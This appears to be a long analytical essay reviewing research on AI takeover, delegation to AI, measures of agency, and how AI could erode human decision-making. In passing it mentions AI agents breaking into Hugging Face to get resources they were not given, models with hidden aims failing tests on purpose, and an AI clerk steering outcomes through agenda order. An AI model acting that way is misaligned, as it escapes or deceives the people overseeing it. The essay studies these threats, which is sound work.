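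Ball argues that humans should keep their primacy because they built civilisation and are its stewards, and because they have their own lives to lead. On the second point, Ball says a citizen doesn't lose the right to choose a path just because a neighbour has better judgement. The second reason seems stronger to me, because it would apply even to people whose ancestors had built nothing. But neither gives companies a competitive reason to keep people in charge, so Ball also needs a way to restrain competition.

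According to The Harvard Salient's highly critical *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball said in his lecture on 22 October that people should stop creating the kinds of AI system that could cause the most serious problems. He also wanted tighter rules on data, clearer limits on the power of AI systems, and restrictions that would confine some information about AI to a trusted few. He accepted that this would mean giving up some classical liberal principles and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he feared that a ban would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did with narcotics. He said that the AI people did build would help them ask "new and bolder questions".

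The Harvard Salient objects that these restrictions would give a few companies, presumably including Ball's employer, a monopoly. That could happen, and it would leave most people with little power, but humans would still be in charge. The bigger obstacle to keeping humans in charge this way is that the restrictions must bind every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

Leaders of AI companies now say publicly that they oppose a handover. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humans would and should safely hand over authority to AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed this portrayal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke up for human control. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reported that Anthropic's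 Dario Amodei called the suggestion that he favoured a handover "absurd". He thinks efficiency never justifies giving up self-determination, and that this argument against autocracy applies equally to government by AI.

Amodei also distinguishes between AI governing the world and AI doing whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear in those examples, but much of government consists of tasks. A tax office that lets AI write guidance, choose whom to audit and hear appeals has delegated a lot of governing, even if a minister still signs the annual report.

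In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI companies reject handing control to AI but have no workable alternative. For example, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to use AI to monitor other AI, and to keep misaligned systems too far behind to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this requires a limit on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse than a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. He also quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were. If that is true even of organisations whose members dislike giving AI more control, it supports the premise that competition will make people delegate.

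### Models as cultural technology

Both arguments so far treat AI systems as potential decision-makers. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call this a fundamental misconception. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know.

A market price, for example, compresses what thousands of miners, traders and manufacturers know about copper into one number, so a builder can respond to a shortage without knowing what caused it. Such summaries leave things out, sometimes with terrible results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks focused on a few variables and paid little attention to the growing instability in housing. Large models similarly compress a vast amount of human writing and let people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a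 job application indirectly gets help from thousands of earlier applicants and from the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues think large models are not agents. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs about it and come up with new goals. They argue that large models generate likely text with no conception of truth or falsity, and that making them bigger won't turn them into agents. If they are right, these models won't want to end human control, even if several hundred million copies are running.

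The best reply is that developers have since connected these models to tools, trained them by trial and error to complete long tasks, and let them work for hours without supervision. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took in information about their surroundings and acted on it to get something they hadn't been given. That makes them agents in the sense that matters for seizure, whether or not they have a conception of truth. Farrell and colleagues accepted in 2025 that artificial systems could in principle acquire the abilities of intelligent agents, but thought the existing ones were very far from doing so. Ball adds that it is hard to deny AI "genuine understanding" when it makes progress on problems that people have failed to solve for decades or centuries.

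The delegation argument doesn't require AI systems to be agents. Markets and bureaucracies can work against people's interests without wanting to, as Farrell and colleagues themselves emphasise. But if AI is a new kind of bureaucracy, it could be the first to work without human officials, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, and who have to live under the same government as everyone else.

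Farrell and colleagues have a good answer to this too. Societies have repeatedly built institutions to control their cultural and social technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. People inside and outside the industries concerned campaigned for a long time to get them. On this view, people could do the same with AI, and talk of a battle between humans and machines distracts them from the struggle over which humans will benefit. The main question is whether future campaigners will still have enough influence to win. Printers and bankers needed customers and workers, but according to the delegation argument, automated institutions will need both much less.

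### Slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, and they think too few people take both seriously.

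In medicine, for example, enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Sceptics answer that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask how to make them faster without making them less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that technologies spread much more slowly than inventors improve them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electric power took about forty years to make factories much more productive. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little, and the large gains came only when owners redesigned the whole factory.

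This counts against the delegation argument because it implies that AI will not replace human work and thought as soon as it can. It also casts doubt on Karnofsky's second premise, since a population of capable AI systems might take a long time to build factories and weapons.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Running a country is a very open-ended task, so if the gap persists, AI might take over most programming long before it is fit to run a ministry. Ministers might still rely on it before then, because it is hard to tell whether anyone is governing well, and a government short of money might accept cheap advice that it couldn't evaluate.

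A displacement that took forty years would still count, because forty years is a short time in history. Competitors could also overtake the slowest organisations before they adapt. Ball's automated company would have no staff to retrain and no middle managers to persuade, so it could grow while older companies were still deciding how to use AI. It would still need licences, customers and courts, so the obstacles outside companies probably matter more than those inside them.

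Slow change is therefore valuable mainly because it gives people time. Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand AI harms that people fail to prevent. They regard this resilience as the most neglected defence.

### Resistance

People might also use the time to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. These accounts include only positive feedback, where each loss of human influence leads to more. Jedlička thinks there would also be negative feedback, as people noticed what was happening and organised against it.

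Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier workers were. He imagines politics dividing between an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people who depend on the AI industry for their living and a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy.

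What people believe about AI could matter as much as what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks the expectation of extremely advanced AI could be enough to cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a social singularity. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. For people to be disempowered worldwide, it would have to happen despite all these differences.

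The disputed premise is that competition will keep people delegating to AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt, but Jedlička thinks they dismiss it too quickly by assuming that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it. Yet the possibility of such suppression is also the best reply to him, because the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived even though their government still had to rely on human soldiers. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so the threat of a strike weakens as AI does more of the work.

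A simple model shows why timing matters so much. Let *x* be the share of important decisions that people have delegated to AI, and let *a* be the rate at which competition spreads delegation. Resistance requires grievances, which increase with *x*, and leverage, which increases with the remaining share, 1 − *x*. If *b* measures how readily people organise, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *bx*(1 − *x*))

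In this model, resistance is strongest when people have delegated half of the decisions. If *b* is less than four times *a*, resistance slows delegation but never stops it. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, delegation stops at about 28 per cent of decisions. If people start resisting only after they have delegated more than about 72 per cent, AI eventually makes nearly all of the decisions. The numbers are invented, but they show how Jedlička could be right that people can stop the process early on, and Kulveit and colleagues right that they can't stop it later.

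Conflict could also speed up delegation. A government that expects its officials to strike has a reason to automate their jobs, and a country at war may give AI more authority than it would in peacetime. The effect of differences between countries is also uncertain, because a country that kept people in charge could become a model for others or fall behind neighbours that didn't.

### Ownership and the off switch

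People could keep ownership of AI systems and the power to switch them off, which seems to be a simple remedy for both seizure and delegation.

Owners need to know whether anyone has followed their instructions. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, which works tolerably well because auditors, journalists and rival managers can expose bad management, and directors can replace whoever is responsible. The owner of an automated company might depend on AI for the accounts, the audit and the search for a replacement. If Ball is right, competitors would also overtake any owner who insisted on checking everything in person. Even legal title depends on courts and police. If AI systems ran those as well, people would keep their property only as long as the systems respected it.

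The law may not reserve ownership for people and their companies either. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as companies can. They argue that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe, since AI systems that can profit from trading with people have more to lose by attacking them. These rights might well make seizure less likely, but they would also allow AI systems to accumulate wealth that no human owned, which would remove one of the remaining limits on delegation.

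Even if ownership did give people real control, very few people might hold it. If a thousand owners directed all the world's AI, humans would remain the main drivers of history, although nearly everyone would be as powerless as if AI had taken over.

To stop a seizure with an off switch, people would have to notice it in time, find the copies and agree to act, and the AI systems Karnofsky describes would try to prevent all three. With delegation, the switch could work perfectly and still be too harmful to use, because if AI ran the hospitals, ports and banks, turning it off would hurt people immediately. Switching a system off also doesn't settle what should replace it, so an off switch alone lets people stop things but not direct them.

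Still, a power that people seldom use can have a lot of influence. A chef who expects to lose his job over bad food may cook well for years without anyone threatening him. But the threat has to be credible, which depends on what people could do after carrying it out. A government that had kept enough trained staff could switch off a faulty AI tax system and collect taxes without it for a year. A government that had dismissed its tax inspectors and stopped training new ones would still have the legal right and the technical means to switch the system off, but it would probably have to live with the faults.

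## Measuring how much of an agent a system is

Farrell and colleagues think large models are not agents, while Karnofsky's takeover scenario requires hundreds of millions of AI systems that are. Part of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for whether something is an agent at all, and measures of how strongly it has some part of agency.

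### Tests for being an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances we can take to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we assume it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. For example, someone bidding against a computer program in an online auction does best to treat the program as a buyer with desires and a spending limit.

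For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is useful for predicting it. This test can be applied to cats, countries and software without taking a view on consciousness. But it is easy to pass. One could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is colder, although we can predict just as much from the rule that the heating comes on below 20. The intentional stance is most useful when a system can reach the same end by many routes, as a strong chess program can.

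In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set a harder test, with three conditions that an agent must meet. One is individuality, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell meets this condition because it makes its own membrane, but gas in a tank fails because only the tank holds it together.

An agent must also be the source of its activity. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. An agent does not have to supply the energy itself. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it. The difference between acting and being acted on is not always visible. Someone who dives off a cliff follows almost the same path as someone who falls, but the diver used their muscles to change which forces would take over. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that an agent sometimes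 changes the conditions under which it and its environment interact.

Finally, an agent needs norms of its own, which it can fail to meet. The tremors of Parkinson's disease don't satisfy this condition because they serve none of the patient's aims, even though they start in the patient's body. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds itself and moves itself, and sugar is good for it because it would die without food.

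Barandiaran and colleagues think the concept of agency could also cover collective organisations. A state recruits its own officials and guards its own borders, and it can collapse if it does these things badly, so it could reasonably be called an agent in its own right. The same goes for a company that must make money to survive.

### Do language models pass?

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models do not meet the conditions for agency. They fail on individuality because people build and maintain them, and because it is unclear where the system begins and ends. Candidates for the system include the text, the mathematical operations that transform it, and the computers that run them, which work the same way whatever they are processing. The models fail on norms because developers set their goals and nothing is at stake for the models if they do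 badly. They could often identify their mistakes when asked, but did not notice them otherwise.

Barandiaran and Almendros judged that language models only partly failed the requirement that an agent be the source of its own activity. A bare language model responds to a prompt and keeps no trace of it. They compared it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes. They accepted that stored memories, planning, self-checking and tools made models less passive, but pointed out that errors build up when nobody corrects them. For example, a system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

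This part of the argument is weaker now than when it was made. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the same chance is 95 per cent, and current systems find and fix many of their own errors without being asked. It is also hard to argue that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only reacting to their first prompts.

The other two objections are stronger. An AI agent with a long memory still doesn't make its own hardware or pay for its own electricity. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) note that people still specify most of these systems' goals, leaving the systems to choose sub-goals and plans. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) reserve full agency for things that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only living organisms, and regard AI agents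 as giving an impression of agency.

But this definition counts bacteria as agents and excludes a system able to run a factory, so it is of limited use for predicting who will run factories. Soldiers affect the outcome of wars even though governments chose the goals they fight for. The individuality condition still matters to displacement, because a system that can't maintain itself depends on whoever maintains it. An AI system that earned money, rented its own servers and shut down if the money ran out would come much closer to meeting the conditions, and people would have lost one of the main ways of controlling it.

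### Empowerment

A yes-or-no test can't say whether one agent can do more than another. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. It treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, through which the agent sends messages to its own future self. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. In the notation of Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, the empowerment of an agent over *n* steps is

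max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ ; *O*ₙ)

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the agent's actions and *O*ₙ is what it observes after the last of them. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. A car with a full tank gives its driver more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even if neither car is driven.

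If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is, and can see which square it is on. In open space, it can end up on five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can end up on only three squares and its empowerment is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. In two steps, it can reach 13 squares from open space and six from the corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

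Unreliable controls reduce empowerment. A light switch that always works gives one bit of empowerment. If the light does the opposite of the switch's setting one time in ten, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the switch has no effect on the light, it falls to zero.

Measuring empowerment requires no assumptions about what an agent wants, so one can apply the measure to a robot, a rat or a ministry. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how important the agent's choices are. Someone with a lamp that can show a million colours has about 20 bits of empowerment over the lamp, whereas a president deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack has one bit over the launch.

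### Plasticity

Agents also respond to the world. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the degree to which its observations can influence its actions. At each step, they measure how much information the observations so far provide about the agent's next action, beyond what its earlier actions provide, and they add up these amounts. A machine that always does the same thing or works through a fixed list of actions has no plasticity.

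They then prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The proof relies on a symmetry in their setup. An agent turns a history of signals into an action, and an environment turns a history of signals into an observation, so the two can swap roles if actions and observations are relabeled. When Alice and Bob play poker, Bob observes Alice's bets, so her capacity to influence him equals his capacity to be influenced by her.

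This is nearly true by definition, but it is useful for the delegation argument. If people increasingly do whatever AI systems advise, the theorem implies that people becoming more responsive and AI systems becoming more powerful are the same change. An AI system's empowerment therefore grows when more people act on what it tells them, even if nobody gives it any new authority.

An agent's empowerment and plasticity can also conflict. Abel and colleagues prove that their sum over the same period can't exceed a limit that depends on how many signals the agent and environment exchange and how many different signals are available. If every signal is a yes or a no, the limit is about one bit per exchange. An agent whose actions determine everything it sees can't learn anything new from what it sees.

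Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the left end, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light, so the mouse can learn about the process but can't affect the light. At the right end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing about the process. The rooms in between mix the two.

A dictator whose officials report only what he has told them to report controls his reports perfectly but learns nothing about his country from them. The same would apply to an AI system that controlled all of its sources of information. This trade-off between control and learning applies only within a single period, so an agent can listen first and act later, as competent governments try to do.

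Under this definition, every agent in an environment without randomness has zero plasticity, even one that is learning its way around a maze. In a fixed maze, the agent's past moves already determine what it sees, so its observations add no information. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead.

### Goal-directedness

An agent can have a lot of empowerment without trying to achieve anything. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure of trying. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

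Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider a mouse at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. For each level they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then pick whichever level predicts the real mouse best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same figure for a coin toss. With natural logarithms,

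(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, as would any system on a goal it couldn't affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure detects whether cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse likes it.

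MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they made the target larger, even a perfect agent scored lower for reaching it, because more kinds of behaviour would have succeeded and success was therefore weaker evidence of trying. This is a good reason to be careful about reading purpose into history. A conqueror who enlarges an empire in some way gives much less evidence of a plan than one who takes five particular ports.

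Historians can't calculate the score for a conqueror, because that requires running different behaviours in the same environment, and they only have records of what did happen. The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, and a system may seem to have no goal if nobody thought to check for the one it has.

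A low score could also mean that a system is trying hard but is bad at the task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates effort from ability by dividing what an agent gains over random behaviour by what it would gain if it used its abilities fully. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height as a separate task, then used the result to calculate how tall its towers should have been. For instance, if random towers average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's ability would give 16.8 and its actual towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or two-thirds.

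Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Those models are now obsolete, so we can learn little about today's systems from the scores. But the distinction between ability and goal-directedness is still important, because an AI system could be more able than any official and yet put only part of that ability into the work people give it. Everitt and colleagues also point out that less than full goal-directedness can be a virtue, since most people think one should try to make money but not by fraud.

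### Looking inside

All these scores rely on behaviour, but a system with hidden aims might behave well while doing so served those aims, or even fail a test on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal activity. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, to find its way to a goal square on grids with varying numbers of walls.

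The model did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. It was also fully capable of fetching a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. The model may have learned from human writing that keys in games are usually worth having, but someone who watched only these runs might conclude that it had a slight desire for keys.

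Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are small programs that read a network's internal activity. With these they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. The map is useful because a move that looks aimless on the real grid can make sense on a mistaken one. They also found traces of plans several moves long. These were clearer before the model wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when its internal activity was more about the next move.

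This is direct evidence of a world model, but in a very simple world where the researchers knew the correct map and the assigned goal. Finding an unknown goal in a system that deals with millions of people would be far harder.

### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), written by many of the researchers behind the work on plasticity, argues that measurement alone cannot settle whether something is an agent. According to the paper, anyone who measures agency must first make four choices, which together form a "reference frame".

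The observer has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The observer must also choose which variables to include in a causal account, because a system can count as an agent under one choice but not another. The observer decides which goals count, too. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of calling for 20 degrees, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. The observer also decides which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question adapts to the question in one sense but never changes in another.

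Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They argue convincingly that agency depends on a frame of reference, but "arbitrary" goes too far. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet police can enforce speed limits because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that one could choose among frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which is roughly Dennett's approach.

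Where we draw a system's boundary is the choice that most affects whether we conclude that non-human agents have displaced humans. Suppose an AI system sets every price and chooses every supplier for a large retailer. If we draw the boundary around the software, a non-human agent is running a business. If we draw it around the retailer, a company is running its business as before, with better equipment. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the retailer and still disagree about whether displacement had occurred. It would be more useful for them to ask what would happen if the shareholders wanted something the software was not pursuing, because the answer doesn't depend on whether they call the software or the retailer the agent.

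### Agency in parts

Chai and Railton suggest replacing the single scale with a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. A driverless taxi plans well and makes its own decisions in an emergency, but its passenger chooses the destination. The taxi is better at planning and the larva is freer from outside control, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other.

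The parts of agency can also belong to different systems. On a merchant ship, the owner chooses the cargo's destination, the navigator plans the route, the lookout knows where the rocks are and the crew handle the ship. The voyage has goals, planning, knowledge and the power to act, but no one person supplies all four. A powerful AI system might only make plans, just as a chess teacher can find the best move for either side without caring who wins. People tend to imagine that such a system would have all four parts because humans normally do.

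Examining each part of a system separately could miss an agent. A planner might seem to have no goals, and the machinery that carries out its plans might seem to have no foresight, but together they might pursue an aim very effectively. A planner that is supposed to have no goals may also have picked some up in training, and these could distort its advice.

It also matters which parts people keep. If they supply the goals but can't judge the plans, they may approve plans that serve those goals badly. If they keep only the power to act, they can do little more than stop the system. Companies and states have an advantage over individuals because they already divide these functions among many people and can replace one part at a time. A company can replace its planning department with a better planner, but a person who replaces their own judgement can contribute little beyond saying what they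 want.

### Agency without influence

A system can score highly on every one of these measures and still have no effect on history. An AI agent in a sealed simulation might plan well, learn quickly and have high empowerment over its simulated world without anyone outside ever looking at the results. The work on plasticity also implies that an agent, however capable, has no empowerment over an environment that its actions don't affect.

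Even outside a simulation, empowerment covers only effects that the agent will observe within a chosen period, so it leaves out any effects after the agent's death. The measures also don't show whether an agent is replaceable, as Engels thought Napoleon was.

A virus, by contrast, would probably fail the conditions of individuality and of being the source of its activity, because it has no metabolism, does almost nothing outside a cell, and depends on the cells it infects to copy it. Yet smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, which changed who ruled two continents. As with the Black Death, a low score for agency is good evidence that something doesn't steer history, but not that it lacks causal influence.

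## Measuring who decides in a society

Parliaments, boards and cabinets make most large decisions, so measuring one AI system at a time can't show whether people are still in charge. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures the group instead. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

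### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. In a council of nine that needs six votes to pass a motion, seven members who agree are a decisive coalition but not a minimal one, because six would be enough.

Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, which shows whether many different groups could settle a matter or only a few. They also track the size of the minimal coalitions and the number of people and AI systems in each.

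There are 84 ways to choose six members out of nine, so the council has 84 minimal coalitions. The table shows how the makeup of these coalitions changes if AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 56 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 77 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 83 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
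| 5 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 83 | 1 |

As AI systems gain seats, the composition of the minimal coalitions changes a lot, but their number and size stay the same, so tracking only number and size would miss the change. With three AI members, the six people can still pass anything they all support. With four, the five people can no longer decide alone. AI systems can't decide alone until they have six seats, so with four or five AI members each side needs the other.

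As AI members replace humans on a council, the humans lose the ability to pass motions when they disagree before they lose it entirely. Suppose a nine-member council needs six votes to pass a motion. If all the members are human, three can dissent and the motion still passes. With three AI members, a single human dissenter means the other five humans need an AI member's vote. Real councils are rarely unanimous, so human control could weaken well before a fourth AI member joins and leaves the humans short of six votes even when they all agree.

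Any four members can also block a motion. The value of blocking depends on what happens when nothing passes. If last year's budget continues automatically, members who like it can keep it by blocking a new one. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. A rule that every motion needs at least three human votes would stop six AI members from deciding alone, but it wouldn't let the three remaining people pass anything themselves.

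### Three ways to lose influence

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose the council shrinks from nine people to three, with two votes needed for a decision, because software now does the rest of the work. The number of minimal coalitions falls from 84 to three, and their size falls from six to two. This change concentrates power in a few people without giving an AI system a vote.

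In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group, as in the table. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). The fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI took part in six of seven meetings in 2025. The government chooses the board's eight members, seven of whom are human, according to the fund's *Board of Directors*. If motions need a majority of all eight, five humans can pass one without SKAI, but SKAI can supply the fifth vote when only four humans are in favor. Its analysis may matter more than its vote, because the analysis can influence all seven human members.

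Agenda control means AI shapes which options people get to consider. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI left out.

Agenda control can work even when people see every option. Suppose nine people have to choose between a park, a school and a road, and an AI clerk with no vote sets the order of business. Three members rank the options park, school, road; three rank them school, road, park; and three rank them road, park, school. In pairwise votes, the park beats the school, the school beats the road, and the road beats the park, each by six votes to three.

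If the clerk first puts the school against the road, the school wins but then loses to the park. If the first vote is between the road and the park, the school wins in the end, and if it is between the park and the school, the road does. The clerk can therefore get any result it likes, even though all nine people vote honestly each time. Members could anticipate this and vote tactically, but a clerk that expected them to could still get its way by choosing a different order.

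Preferences don't often form such a circle, and it is simpler for the clerk to leave an option out. If the clerk never mentions the road, the park wins. In both cases, all 84 minimal coalitions are still entirely human, so counting coalition members would not reveal the clerk's influence. An investigator would have to compare the AI's options with the ones people would have found on their own. Boudreaux says he now sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything. A board could do the same and then record how often its final choice came from its own list.

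AI can also affect a decision by misdescribing the situation. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) recounts an Australian case in which two directors wanted to get rid of a third and consulted ChatGPT rather than a lawyer. ChatGPT treated the matter as an employee's poor performance and relied on a clause that the company's constitution did not contain. The two directors acted, and a judge found that they had treated the third oppressively. ChatGPT had no vote, and the directors could have ignored it.

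In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a human dictator, or all nine members of a council that must decide unanimously. The end state therefore amounts to displacement only if AI systems make up all or most of the coalition.

### Losing control through advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures how much control one person loses to an AI system that can only give advice. The person follows the advice in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The index at time *t* is

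Dis*ₜ* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(advised)*ₜ*]

*V*(alone) is the value of what the person could have achieved from the start without the adviser, and E[*V*(advised)*ₜ*] is the expected value of what they can achieve from time *t* onwards with the adviser. Both values are based on the goals the person had at the start. The index is positive if the adviser has left the person worse off and negative if it has left them better off.

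Oberman splits the index into two losses and a credit. The first loss, displacement in his narrower sense of the word, comes from lasting changes to the person's situation. The second, the channel loss, is the fall in what the person can guarantee themselves, whatever the adviser recommends. The credit is how much better the actual adviser does than the worst possible one.

Suppose a student can do a hard exercise each evening, which is worth 1 to her, or an easy one, which is worth nothing. Alone, she would always do the hard one. Now she follows an AI tutor's recommendation 30 per cent of the time. If the tutor always recommended the easy exercise, she would average 0.7 an evening, so her channel loss is 0.3. If it actually always recommends the hard one, she gets 1 every evening, the credit is 0.3 and the index is zero. But she can still guarantee herself only 0.7, because she would sometimes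 follow the tutor even if its advice got worse, which doesn't show while they agree. There would also be displacement if the tutor had persuaded her to leave a course she couldn't rejoin.

The index depends on several assumptions:

- The adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Otherwise, more reliance would not always give the adviser more power.
- When people don't follow the advice, they act as if they had never heard it. A real driver who hears "turn left" might guess that there is traffic ahead and find a third route. Oberman shows that people who use advice in this way can guarantee themselves at least as much as the model implies, so it may overstate their loss. Some people do simply comply, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found chatbot users who seemed to carry out AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word.
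- The person's goals and unaided abilities stay the same. If the driver forgets how to navigate, that is a further loss which the index leaves out. It also leaves out any change that the adviser makes to what the person wants.
- A single number describes how much the person relies on the adviser, although someone might trust an AI about tax and ignore it about marriage.

In the model, a user's reliance on the adviser can grow. If reliance is now ε, in the next round it is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η measures how strongly a message builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. Oberman assumes that the adviser is rewarded with the user's approval, and that users who rely on the adviser more give more approval.

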